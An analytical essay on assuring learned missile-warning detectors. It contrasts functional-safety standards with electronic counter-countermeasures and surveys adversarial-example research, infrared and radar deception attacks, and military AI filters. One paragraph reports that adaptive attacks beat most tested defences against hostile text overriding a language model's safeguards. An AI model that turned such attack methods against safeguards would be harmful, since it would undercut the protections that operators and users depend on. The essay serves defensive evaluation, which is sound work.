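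ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles and sets the safety integrity level differently. Engineers rate how badly people could be hurt, how often a vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could keep control. Together, these ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. At level D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours.

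Rating how often a situation arises makes sense when traffic and weather determine the frequency. A fault that matters only on icy bridges deserves less effort than one that matters on every journey. But an opponent who knew of the fault could wait at an icy bridge, and the rating would then be too low.

### What the process makes builders do

Several of the model's strengths do not depend on failure rates. Before designing a system, builders must write down each safety function, the dangerous event it addresses and the level it must meet. They must keep this specification up to date for as long as the system is in use, which Lundteigen puts at 10 to 30 years or more for a typical plant. A reviewer can then check the system against a stated target instead of inferring the target from what the system does.

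Builders also link each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and to the test that checks it. If a test fails, engineers can see which hazard the system no longer protects against. In aviation, the links extend to the source code, so a reviewer can also look for code that serves no requirement.

After a modification, engineers must return to the earliest stage it affects. If they change the reactor's temperature limit, they must check whether the original hazard analysis still holds, then repeat the design and testing that depend on it. For a learned detector, retraining would count as a modification, even if the program's code stayed the same. Operators must also record failures, recalculate the reliability and test more often if the system performs worse than its designers expected. While a safety function is out of service, they need other protection.

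Finally, people other than the designers must judge the result. At the lower levels the assessor may be a colleague outside the project, but at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. Specialist companies such as TÜV and Exida certify products for sale. The third edition adds minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment.

Rules like these are meant to prevent the kind of mistakes that caused NORAD's false warnings of 1979 and 1980. They would have required someone to justify running an attack simulation on the live warning system.

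### Malice in IEC 61508

The civil safety standard IEC 61508 covers malice. Clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition requires engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find a foreseeable security threat, they should analyse it. Under clause 7.5.2.2, they should then analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. For guidance, both clauses refer to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems.

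The standard requires engineers to consider malevolent action as a source of hazards ("shall"), but only recommends the two analyses that follow ("should").

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, went through the clauses one by one in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* (Ladkin, 2017). He points out that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to make a system more secure. Part 2, on hardware, does not mention security. Part 3, on software, requires a component's manual to describe any security measures its makers took, so makers who took none can still meet this requirement.

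Ladkin checked the standards against weaknesses that investigators had recorded at nuclear power plants. Staff had charged their phones from control-room computers, installers had left factory passwords unchanged, and networks had undocumented internet connections. He concluded that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511, its descendant for process plants, would eliminate any of these weaknesses. This seems harsh on IEC 61511, which requires a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks it identifies. A competent assessor ought to find a factory password, though the standard leaves a great deal to the assessor.

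The draft third edition still requires engineers to consider malevolent action in the hazard analysis. It describes protective measures as essential if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, but leaves those measures to other documents. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the catalogue entry for the finished text of Part 1, confirms this arrangement. It also refers to "a security risk" where the draft had "a cybersecurity risk", and the new wording more easily covers attacks from outside the computer. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

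### Deception through the sensor

Most of this discussion concerns intruders who get into a system and change something. An opponent may not need to get into a missile warner, because a lamp that brightens like an approaching missile can fool it from outside.

Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* calls this "external malaction". The attacker uses a service that the system offers to its surroundings, without altering the system, and the system responds as its designers specified. Ladkin's example is a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a computer with requests, but the lamp also fits the definition.

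Clause 7.4.2.3 appears to cover the lamp too. Shining it at a warner is malevolent and, for a military aircraft, certainly foreseeable, so a careful hazard analysis would include it. But the guidance then leads to IEC 62443, which deals with matters such as user accounts, network boundaries and software updates, none of which can keep a false signal out of an optical sensor. An engineer who follows the standard will therefore identify the hazard but find no civil method for dealing with it, and will need ECCM to design a sensor that rejects the lamp.

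IEC 61508 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is also hard to apply to attacks. Ladkin thinks probability is the wrong concept for an attack. Engineers can estimate how often a weakness will cause harm if it is triggered only by chance. Once someone can produce the triggering input, the chance of harm depends on that person's motives, which can change overnight while the equipment stays the same.

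An attacker can invalidate even a sound hardware calculation. In the reactor example, the ordinary controls let the temperature rise once in five years. If an intruder instead raises it every day, as in a similar example of Ladkin's, a hidden failure of the protection will lead to a burst within a day. Previously, a routine test would usually have found the failure first. The protection still fails once in 1,000 years, so the expected interval between bursts falls from 10,000 years to about 1,000. An intruder who can also disable the protection can cause a burst at any time.

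Ladkin proposes replacing the probability with a record of how far an attack has progressed: whether anyone knows of the weakness, whether a method of exploiting it exists, and whether the attacker needs internal access to the system. For an attack from outside, no barrier remains once the method exists. This record is useful for ranking weaknesses, but it gives no rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the owner may not know which stage an opponent has reached.

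### Two channels and one cause

Engineers often install two channels, such as two sensors with separate processors, so that either can act if the other fails. Suppose that each channel fails on one demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

Real channels share some causes of failure, such as a power cut, a flood or the same mistake by the same technician. IEC 61508 allows for this with a factor β, the fraction of failures that affect both channels at once. If p is the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is roughly

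βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With β at 5 per cent, the shared failures contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent ones only about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 50 times the figure for independent channels. Adding a third channel of the same kind would barely help, since it would reduce only the smaller term. Lowering β helps much more, and engineers can do this by separating the channels physically, using different designs, and having different people maintain them. Part 6 of the standard gives a scoring method for estimating β from such features.

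Separate teams may still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers, working separately, wrote programs to the same specification. Each program examined radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million test cases and found that different programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and several programmers got the harder parts wrong.

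A deception that defeats both channels is worse than any of these shared faults, because an opponent looks for it and chooses when to use it. If it works every time, the probability that both channels fail in an attack is simply the probability that the opponent uses it:

| Assumption about the two channels | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 per cent of failures are shared | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
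| One deception defeats both, and the opponent uses it in one attack in five | 0.2 |
| One deception defeats both, and the opponent always uses it | 1 |

If the two channels share five per cent of their failures, the pair still falls in the SIL 4 band. If the pair's failure probability is 0.2, it does not qualify even for SIL 1, though its components are the same and its hardware calculation is still correct. No survey of past equipment failures would show this difference.

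Two channels can help against deception if the opponent has to fool them in different ways, which is why operators check infrared satellites against radar. A low β does not show that two channels differ in this way. Two cameras from different makers, with separate housings and power supplies, might score very well for independence and still both report the same lamp as a missile.

### When nothing has failed

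Driver-assistance systems exposed another gap in the civil model. A camera may misidentify the side of a pale lorry as bright sky even though every component works and the software matches its specification. This error involves no random failure, and it is hard to call it a design mistake if nobody knows how to design a camera that never makes it.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for the conditions that make a working system misjudge a scene, then change the system or restrict where it operates. They also classify traffic scenes as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. They then use road tests and simulation to find as many unknown hazardous scenes as they can.

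This is closer to a missile warner's problem than anything in IEC 61508. Mistaking a chimney for an exhaust plume is the same kind of error as in the pale lorry case. An enemy's decoy lamp affects the detector in much the same way, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate misuse of the system. The lamp is not clearly either, so engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the standard applies to it.

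The method also works less well against somebody trying to create the hazardous scene. If a scene occurs once in 10 million kilometres of driving, a test of 1 million kilometres has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Engineers can accept that only because few drivers will ever meet the scene in ordinary traffic.

### Standards for machine learning

TR 5469, published in January 2024, explains why machine learning is hard to fit into functional safety. Developers of a learned model rely mainly on data instead of starting from a specification, as they would for a conventional system. Adding examples of common cases may make the model worse at rare ones. A model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. According to TR 5469, some established safety standards forbid AI outright.

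The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I under existing standards. Existing standards are not enough for class II, but known additional methods can cover what they lack. Nobody has yet identified such methods for class III. A neural network that distinguishes missiles from chimneys would probably belong in class II or III, depending on whether the assessors accepted the additional methods.

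One clause of the ISO/IEC report covers resilience to "adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", with sections on general protections and on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. But a technical report only gives information, so a developer can ignore the clause without breaking any rule.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. A joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing it in several parts. According to BSI, the British standards body, the part with worked examples includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. This wording suggests that the part will discuss such threats without specifying a test for them. According to its project page, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, this part was still a committee draft when its comment period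 closed on 11 April 2026.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) covers AI that performs insufficiently or malfunctions. Developers have to consider whether their data are good and complete enough, which other parts of the vehicle could limit the harm from an error, and what evidence would support an argument that the vehicle is safe. The stated scope does not mention hostile inputs. In March 2026 ISO registered a proposal for a fuller standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles* gives the proposal's scope as dangerous behaviour "due to AI errors". Misreading a sign because somebody has tampered with it is also an error, so the committee could include deception without changing the scope.

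Aviation has gone furthest in writing detailed rules and has set the narrowest limits. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is the committee's review of where existing standards fall short. One problem is that reviewers cannot trace an individual number inside a neural network to a requirement.

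SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, describes the draft standard that followed. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It also stops at development assurance level C, so developers could not use it for software whose failure might be catastrophic. If assessors decided that a missed missile could destroy the aircraft and graded the warner accordingly, a learned detection rule would be outside the standard. (Military aircraft need not follow it in any case.)

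The first edition leaves out information security. The committee set up a separate group for it in July 2025, while still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot on the main text. The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but its EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 as the target for both the standard and an assessment of security concerns. Aviation's existing security guidance, DO-326A, covers malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance, and so presumably jamming.

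The third edition of IEC 61508 will bring machine learning into the general standard for the first time. The 2025 draft applies directly to class I software, and to class II software if the developer also follows TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although a manufacturer may still claim a safety integrity level (SIL) for the hardware that runs it. A missile warner could therefore have a processor certified to SIL 3 and a learned detection rule with no SIL, and a buyer would have to read the certificate closely to notice.

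## 2013–2026: Deceiving learned detectors

A neural network can classify a missile as empty sky even when nothing in its hardware or code has failed. Researchers have known since 2013 that an opponent who searches for such errors can usually find one quickly.

### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network misclassify it. They found one for every picture they tried, and the altered versions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, so an attacker can sometimes develop them on a substitute network.

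Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this down mostly to simple addition. For small changes, a network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose an image has 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 in total), with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out, typically changing the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × √4,096, or 0.064. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten the rest by the same amount. Every change then lowers the score, by a total of 0.01 × 0.1 × 4,096, or about 4.1. If a missile scores 3 and the detector's threshold is zero, the attacker's change hides it, but the noise typically does not.

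Pulse compression relies on the same arithmetic, except that there the radar's designer arranges the alignment, and here the attacker does.

Noise would have to land 47 standard deviations from its average to match the attacker's effect, which will never happen by chance. Testing on recorded scenes, even millions of noisy ones, therefore reveals almost nothing about this weakness. The network's confidence does not reveal it either. In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network classified an image as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after a faint change to the image.

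Opponents don't have to keep their changes small, though. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) has a military example from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a robot's detector on Marines who walked around it, and then eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector caught none of the eight. Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, and it describes one informal trial, but the Marines plainly didn't need to know the network's weights, because looking unlike people walking was enough.

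### Defences that passed their developers' tests

An early defence called defensive distillation trained one network on the softened output probabilities of another. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from about 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed new attacks that succeeded against it every time. Later that year, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they defeated all ten of the methods they examined for recognising altered inputs. The developers of these defences had mostly tested them against existing attacks, which were not designed to get past them.

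Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a common reason for such failures. An attacker normally looks for a damaging change by measuring how steeply the network's score rises or falls as each pixel changes. Some defences round off the input or scramble it at random, which makes the measured slopes zero or meaningless, so the standard attack fails. The damaging inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them using a smooth approximation of the defence. Of nine defences accepted by one conference that year, seven relied mainly on hiding the slopes. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

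By 2020 most developers knew that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way, and circumvented all 13. The sample was not random, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general, but it does show that developers often test their own defences with attacks that are too weak. The Navy's one-off fixes for jammers failed in much the same way.

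The habit has persisted in newer kinds of AI. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop hostile text from overriding a language model's instructions or safeguards. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Language models are very different from infrared sensors, so only the lesson about testing carries over.

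Adversarial training is the one method that has lasted. The computer looks for damaging changes to images while the network is still learning and adds the altered images to the training set. Madry, Makelov and colleagues proposed a strong version in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims the following year. Those claims were modest, however, and progress has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when the attacker could shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. People score only about 90 per cent on images altered in this way, because some of the images come to look like something else. The best networks make almost no errors on unaltered photographs.

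Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind and size of change that developers include in the training data. If they train a missile-warning detector on faint pixel changes, they have no reason to expect it to reject a lamp.

### What a certified guarantee covers

A mathematical proof can end the cycle of defence and attack, at least for changes of a stated size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) described a widely used method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The processor makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so most of the copies an attacked system examines are ones it might have examined anyway. If the leading answer comes up with probability p, no change of length less than

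R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which gives 2.33 when p is 0.99. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. This guarantee holds against any attacker, however well informed, apart from a small, known chance of error in estimating p. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of a large set of photographs against changes of length up to 0.5.

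The method is limited in missile warning because no detector can have a guarantee against changes as large as the signal it is supposed to detect. Turning two dark pixels fully bright is a change of length √2, or about 1.41, which is outside the guarantee in the example. Either a distant lamp or a distant missile could do that. If engineers extended the guarantee for an empty scene to a length of 1.5, the detector would have to answer "no missile" whether a lamp or a missile lit up the two pixels.

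Other certificates deal with patches. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks one part of the image after another, so that at least one mask hides whatever the attacker has added, and then compares the resulting predictions. It certified 62 per cent of photographs against a square patch filling 2 per cent of the image. This works because most of a dog is still visible when a mask covers its ear, but a mask large enough to hide a decoy lamp would also hide a missile a few pixels across.

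Both kinds of certificate guarantee that an answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. Each certificate applies to only one image, so certifying a library of test scenes does not certify a new scene that an aircraft meets. Certifying each new image in flight would be slow, since Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and an aircraft may have only two seconds. The proof also starts from the numbers that reach the processor, and an opponent who dazzles the sensor changes those numbers by far more than any certificate allows.

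### Attacks on infrared detectors

Published physical attacks on infrared detectors mostly try to hide people and vehicles. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces these attacks to 2021, when Zhu and colleagues used a board of small warm bulbs against a pedestrian detector. In recorded video, the board lowered the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false detections, by about 34 points. A blank board of the same size lowered it by about 15. More than two-fifths of the effect therefore came from covering part of the person, which shows why it is useful to compare an attack with a blank control.

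The newest attacks are stronger. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that change how much heat radiation they give off without changing temperature. Patterns added digitally to infrared images succeeded 95.59 per cent of the time. Real patches with a fixed pattern averaged 76.55 per cent across different distances and viewing angles, while patches that switched pattern to suit the background reached up to 91.55 per cent in wild and urban settings. Because the second figure is a maximum and the first an average, the benefit of switching is probably smaller than the difference between them. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and the paper presents the patch as a way for military equipment to survive on the battlefield, so people with military purposes are already studying how to defeat learned infrared detectors.

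The success of infrared patches does not transfer directly to missile warning. A nearby pedestrian fills many pixels, so a pattern on the body can affect the network. According to Chen and colleagues, fine patterns blur at long range because thermal cameras have low resolution. A missile several kilometres away appears as a dot with no visible surface pattern. An opponent can still vary the dot's brightness over time, its spectrum and its movement, the same properties flare designers have adjusted for decades. No published experiment on infrared patches covers that kind of deception.

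Attackers may also be able to deceive a classifier without knowing its internal weights. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) deceived road-sign recognition up to 100 per cent of the time with equipment that cost less than $50. They assumed an attacker who could submit images to the classifier and read its output probabilities, but did not know its weights. They also built a detector for this attack, which scored up to 99 per cent on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. They tested the detector against an attack they already knew, much as the AIM-9P missile was tested against American flares.

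Most training methods let a network learn whatever patterns separate the objects in its data. Zhao and colleagues propose a defence that also uses the fact that some kinds of object are nearly always warmer than others in an infrared image. The brightness of a person and a car changes between a clear day and dusk, but which of them is brighter usually stays the same. During adversarial training, the method compares the order of brightness implied by the network's answers with the true order, and gives more weight to the relations that vary least from scene to scene. In tests on three infrared datasets and six detectors, it improved accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to attacks, blur and noise. In one setting, its average robustness was 9.0 per cent better than that of the next-best method.

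Like good ECCM, this defense relies on a physical difference, so its durability depends on how hard that difference is to remove. Suppose a person's average brightness is 140 on a scale of 255 and the background's is 100. Brightening the background by 30 still leaves the person brighter, but brightening it by 50 reverses the order. Zhao and colleagues claim resistance only to moderate disturbances that do not reverse the order. An adaptive attacker would try to reverse it, and the bulbs and switchable patches show that people can already change how warm an object looks.

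### Finding a few bright pixels

The research field closest to missile warning is infrared small-target detection, the detection of distant objects that appear only a few pixels wide. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reports that deep neural networks now outperform the older methods, which used handwritten rules to separate a target from its background. Real backgrounds vary too much for rules with fixed settings.

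Small targets are hard for networks to detect. One common design repeatedly shrinks the image, which can erase a target only a few pixels wide. Another design, the transformer, compares distant parts of the image and is better at judging whether a bright spot belongs to the background, but it tends to smooth away sharp points such as distant missiles. Many recent networks combine the two designs.

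Labelled recordings are expensive, so developers supplement them with altered copies and artificial targets. Even networks trained on large collections do worse in scenes unlike those in their training data, according to Bouwmans and colleagues. These errors occur without an opponent, but an opponent who knows roughly what the training set contained can choose a place and time to attack that it didn't cover.

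Developers also compress networks to fit small processors. Bouwmans and colleagues describe a method that shrinks a network to a thirteenth of its size, and the compressed network detects targets in ordinary images about as well as the original. Compression changes the network's weights, so a tester who wants to know how an aircraft's missile warner responds to deception should attack the compressed version.

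### Learned processing in radar

Calatrava and colleagues review work by several research groups that have trained networks to recognise radar deception. A typical classifier converts the received signal into a picture of frequency against time and assigns it to a class, such as a clean echo, noise jamming or range-gate pull-off. Researchers usually train and test these classifiers on simulated signals from the same list of techniques. The basic design has to choose one of its classes, so it will assign a new kind of deception to an existing class, which may be "clean echo". Some versions add an "unknown" class, but a jammer designer who can test signals against a similar network can look for signals that avoid that class.

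Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network that identified types of radio transmission. Very weak disturbances designed for the network reduced its accuracy much more than ordinary jamming of the same power.

That result makes learned processing look fragile, but it does not compare learned algorithms with ones that are not learned. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, and the learned algorithms did better. The study used the kind of radar that airports use to look for objects under clothing. A small radar moved across a square 25 centimetres wide and took 31,250 measurements of a target about 23 centimetres away, which an algorithm turned into an image. A second radar near the target transmitted false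 signals, to try either to make the target disappear from the image or to replace it with a different object.

They tested five classical algorithms, which reconstruct the image from equations that engineers wrote, and five learned ones. The table shows the attacker's power as a multiple of the power of the radar's own signal:

| Attacker's aim | Classical: average (range) | Learned: average (range) |
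|---|---|---|
| Hide the target | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.48) | 4.6 (1.6 to 12.5) |
| Replace the target | 0.38 (0.06 to 0.90) | 1.5 (1.2 to 2.2) |

The attacker therefore used 20 times as much power to hide a target from the learned algorithms as from the classical ones, and about four times as much to replace it. Radar engineers would call these ECCM improvement factors of roughly 13 and 6 decibels. One learned algorithm, at 12.5, accounts for much of the first figure. Without it, the learned average falls to 2.6 and the factor to about 12. Even so, every learned algorithm required more power than every classical one for both aims.

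Despite the extra power, the attack was also less effective against the learned algorithms. Their images matched the blank image the attacker wanted at 0.57 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.85 for the classical algorithms. When Dorje and colleagues limited the attacker to a tenth of the radar's power, the learned algorithms' images stayed closer to the true target than to the blank. When the attacker tried to replace the target with another object under the same limit, one of the five learned algorithms produced images that looked more like the attacker's object than the real one.

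The difference may come from how the two kinds of algorithm combine their measurements. The simplest classical algorithm adds them up in a fixed way, so whatever the attacker contributes goes directly into the image. A learned algorithm is fitted to images of real objects and may suppress contributions that do not look like a real object.

Another possible explanation is that the learned algorithms seemed harder to fool because the attack's search was weak. Against that simplest algorithm, the search clearly succeeded, producing almost exactly the image it aimed for. Against the learned algorithms, it stopped well short of its target, and a better search might find a signal that works with less power than this attack used. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had also looked strong because the standard search got stuck.

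Other details limit the comparison. Dorje and colleagues combined measured signals in a computer, because cheap hardware cannot synchronise two radars closely enough to carry out the whole attack. Three of the learned algorithms worked only on simulated data. The attacker knew the system completely, including the signals it received. This is a sensible assumption for a severe test, but an enemy watching a warning radar from a distance would probably know less. The algorithms also form images, whereas a missile-warning detector decides whether to declare a missile. An infrared warner also transmits nothing that an attacker could copy.

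Dorje and colleagues conclude that neither classical nor learned algorithms are robust. Their result is still good evidence against the common assumption that replacing a classical algorithm with a learned one must make a sensor easier to deceive, but it includes no figure that an engineer could apply to a missile-warning detector.

### Learned components in missile warning

The best-documented American project is a filter for false missile tracks. According to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators have to examine these false alarms, but almost none becomes a false warning to commanders. The filter scores each track on dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, and removes those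 it classifies as false. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and no real ones. The contractor, Northrop Grumman, puts the reduction at 70 per cent in *Ground Systems*.

The filter lost no real events in the trial, but the trial may have included too few for this to be conclusive. If the trial had the same mixture as daily operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real events. Losing none of 83 would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the filter discards fewer than about 3.5 per cent of real events. At five or six real events a month, that would not rule out losing one every five months. The developers may well have included more real tracks, which would make the evidence stronger.

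Sodders mentions no trial with decoys or with launches designed to look harmless. The filter learned from archives of real and false tracks, and an opponent controls what its own missiles add to them. A state could fly its test missiles one way for years and save another for war, much as British operators kept most of the Type 85 radar's frequencies off the air in peacetime. A filter like this also creates a new target for deception, because an operator might never see a launch that resembles the discarded tracks.

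The Space Force expected to accept the filter for operations by early 2025, but its public announcements since then do not make clear whether it did. Space Systems Command, which buys the service's satellites and ground equipment, has announced the acceptance of FORGE, new software for processing infrared satellite data. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE will support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock missile warning by early 2027. Neither announcement mentions machine learning.

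Manufacturers of aircraft equipment say more about machine learning but give few details. BAE Systems' *Threat Warning and Survivability in the Modern Battlespace* says the company's newer threat warners, including one that compares two infrared bands, use AI and machine learning. FlightGlobal reports that Raytheon tested a learned radar warning receiver on an F-16 in December 2024. Such a receiver detects the radars that guide missiles, so it would not warn of a heat-seeking missile.

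In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for AI that would combine radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into one picture of missile and space threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software must give each alert a confidence score and show which data it used. Alerts may go to analysts or feed automated processes. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, links the interest in AI to the shortage of interceptors such as the Patriot, because the shortage forces operators to decide quickly what to shoot at.

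The listed requirements do not mention decoys, spoofing or adaptive attacks. The security requirements cover access controls, classified data and known software flaws, and meeting them would not stop a false signal that arrives through a sensor. But companies must document their models and training data for government evaluators, who could use the documents to design adaptive attacks. DIU promises the selected companies more detailed requirements later, and the Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems may add others.

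A confidence score would not reliably warn an operator of deception. The altered panda image produced a more confident answer than the original. Ordinary changes of scene can also produce confident errors, even when nobody is trying to deceive the detector. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) reports an experiment with an Air Force program that had learned to find a single missile viewed at an angle. When it had to find several missiles viewed from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its own estimate was 90 per cent.

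### DARPA's research and the missing test

DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019. It started from the problem that existing defences protected against specific, predefined attacks and failed against others, which is close to Hyatt's complaint about missiles. GARD did not produce a general defence. Its main public products are tools for testing defences, including Armory, which runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, and a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real surroundings. These are useful because developers can no longer choose only the attacks that suit them.

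In 2025 DARPA started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which is building a team to attack military AI as an enemy might. It focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles.

No comparable test of an operational missile-warning detector appears in the public record. The published attacks concern pedestrians, road signs, radio signals and airport scanners, and the published trial of the Space Force's filter used recorded tracks. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret. The Corona laboratory attacked the Talos seeker after the 1960s redesign, but those attacks did not appear in the open literature until 1982, after the missile had left service.

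## Which assurance model suits a learned missile-warning detector

Suppose a satellite's infrared telescope feeds a neural network trained on recordings to distinguish missile launches from fires and sunlit cloud. Before relying on the network, a government hires two assessors, one with a background in ECCM and the other in functional safety.

### Two assessments of one detector

The ECCM assessor would begin with what an opponent could do to hide or imitate a launch, while the functional-safety assessor would begin with the harm that a missed launch or a false warning could cause. The functional-safety assessor would then limit how often each error may happen, and the rest of the two assessors' work would hardly overlap.

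| | ECCM | Functional safety |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about missed launches | Attempts to disguise launches by a team that knows the network, including trials with the real sensor | Detection rate on recorded launches typical of normal use, and failure rates for the hardware |
| Evidence about false warnings | Attempts to imitate a launch with decoys | False alarms counted over long recordings of harmless scenes |
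| Evidence about how the builders worked | Little, beyond what helps an attacker | Written requirements, checks on training data, test records and control of changes |
| Likely blind spots | Mislabelled data, failed chips, test data on a live display | A launch designed to look like a forest fire |
| Who judges | A separate military test team, advised by intelligence analysts and usually working in secret | An independent assessor working from a published standard |
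| Form of the result | A list of what defeated the detector and what each attack required | A failure rate for the hardware and an argument that the rest is acceptable |

The ECCM team could spend a year testing the detector with disguised launches and still not discover that someone had labelled 200 forest fires as missiles. The civil assessor would probably find the labelling errors, but might never consider that a launch crew could try to disguise its missile as a fire.

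### Average and worst case

Suppose the developers can train the network in two ways that produce equal numbers of false alarms. With setting A, it detects 99 per cent of ordinary launches and 40 per cent of launches that the opponent has disguised. For setting B, the developers add disguised launches to the training data, and the network detects 90 per cent of ordinary launches and 85 per cent of disguised ones. If the opponent disguises a fraction d of its launches, the overall detection rates are

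A: 0.99(1 − d) + 0.40d = 0.99 − 0.59d

B: 0.90(1 − d) + 0.85d = 0.90 − 0.05d.

They are equal when 0.54d = 0.09, which means one launch in six.

| Share of launches that the opponent disguises | Setting A detects | Setting B detects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 6 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Half | 69.5% | 87.5% |
| All | 40.0% | 85.0% |

The opponent decides how many launches to disguise, and may save the disguise for a war. A warning centre might then see almost no disguised launches for decades, until an attack in which every launch is disguised. A and B should therefore be compared on their worst cases, which are 40 per cent for A and 85 per cent for B. If disguised launches instead turned up at random, like fog, an engineer who expected them to make up 1 per cent of the total would be right to choose A.

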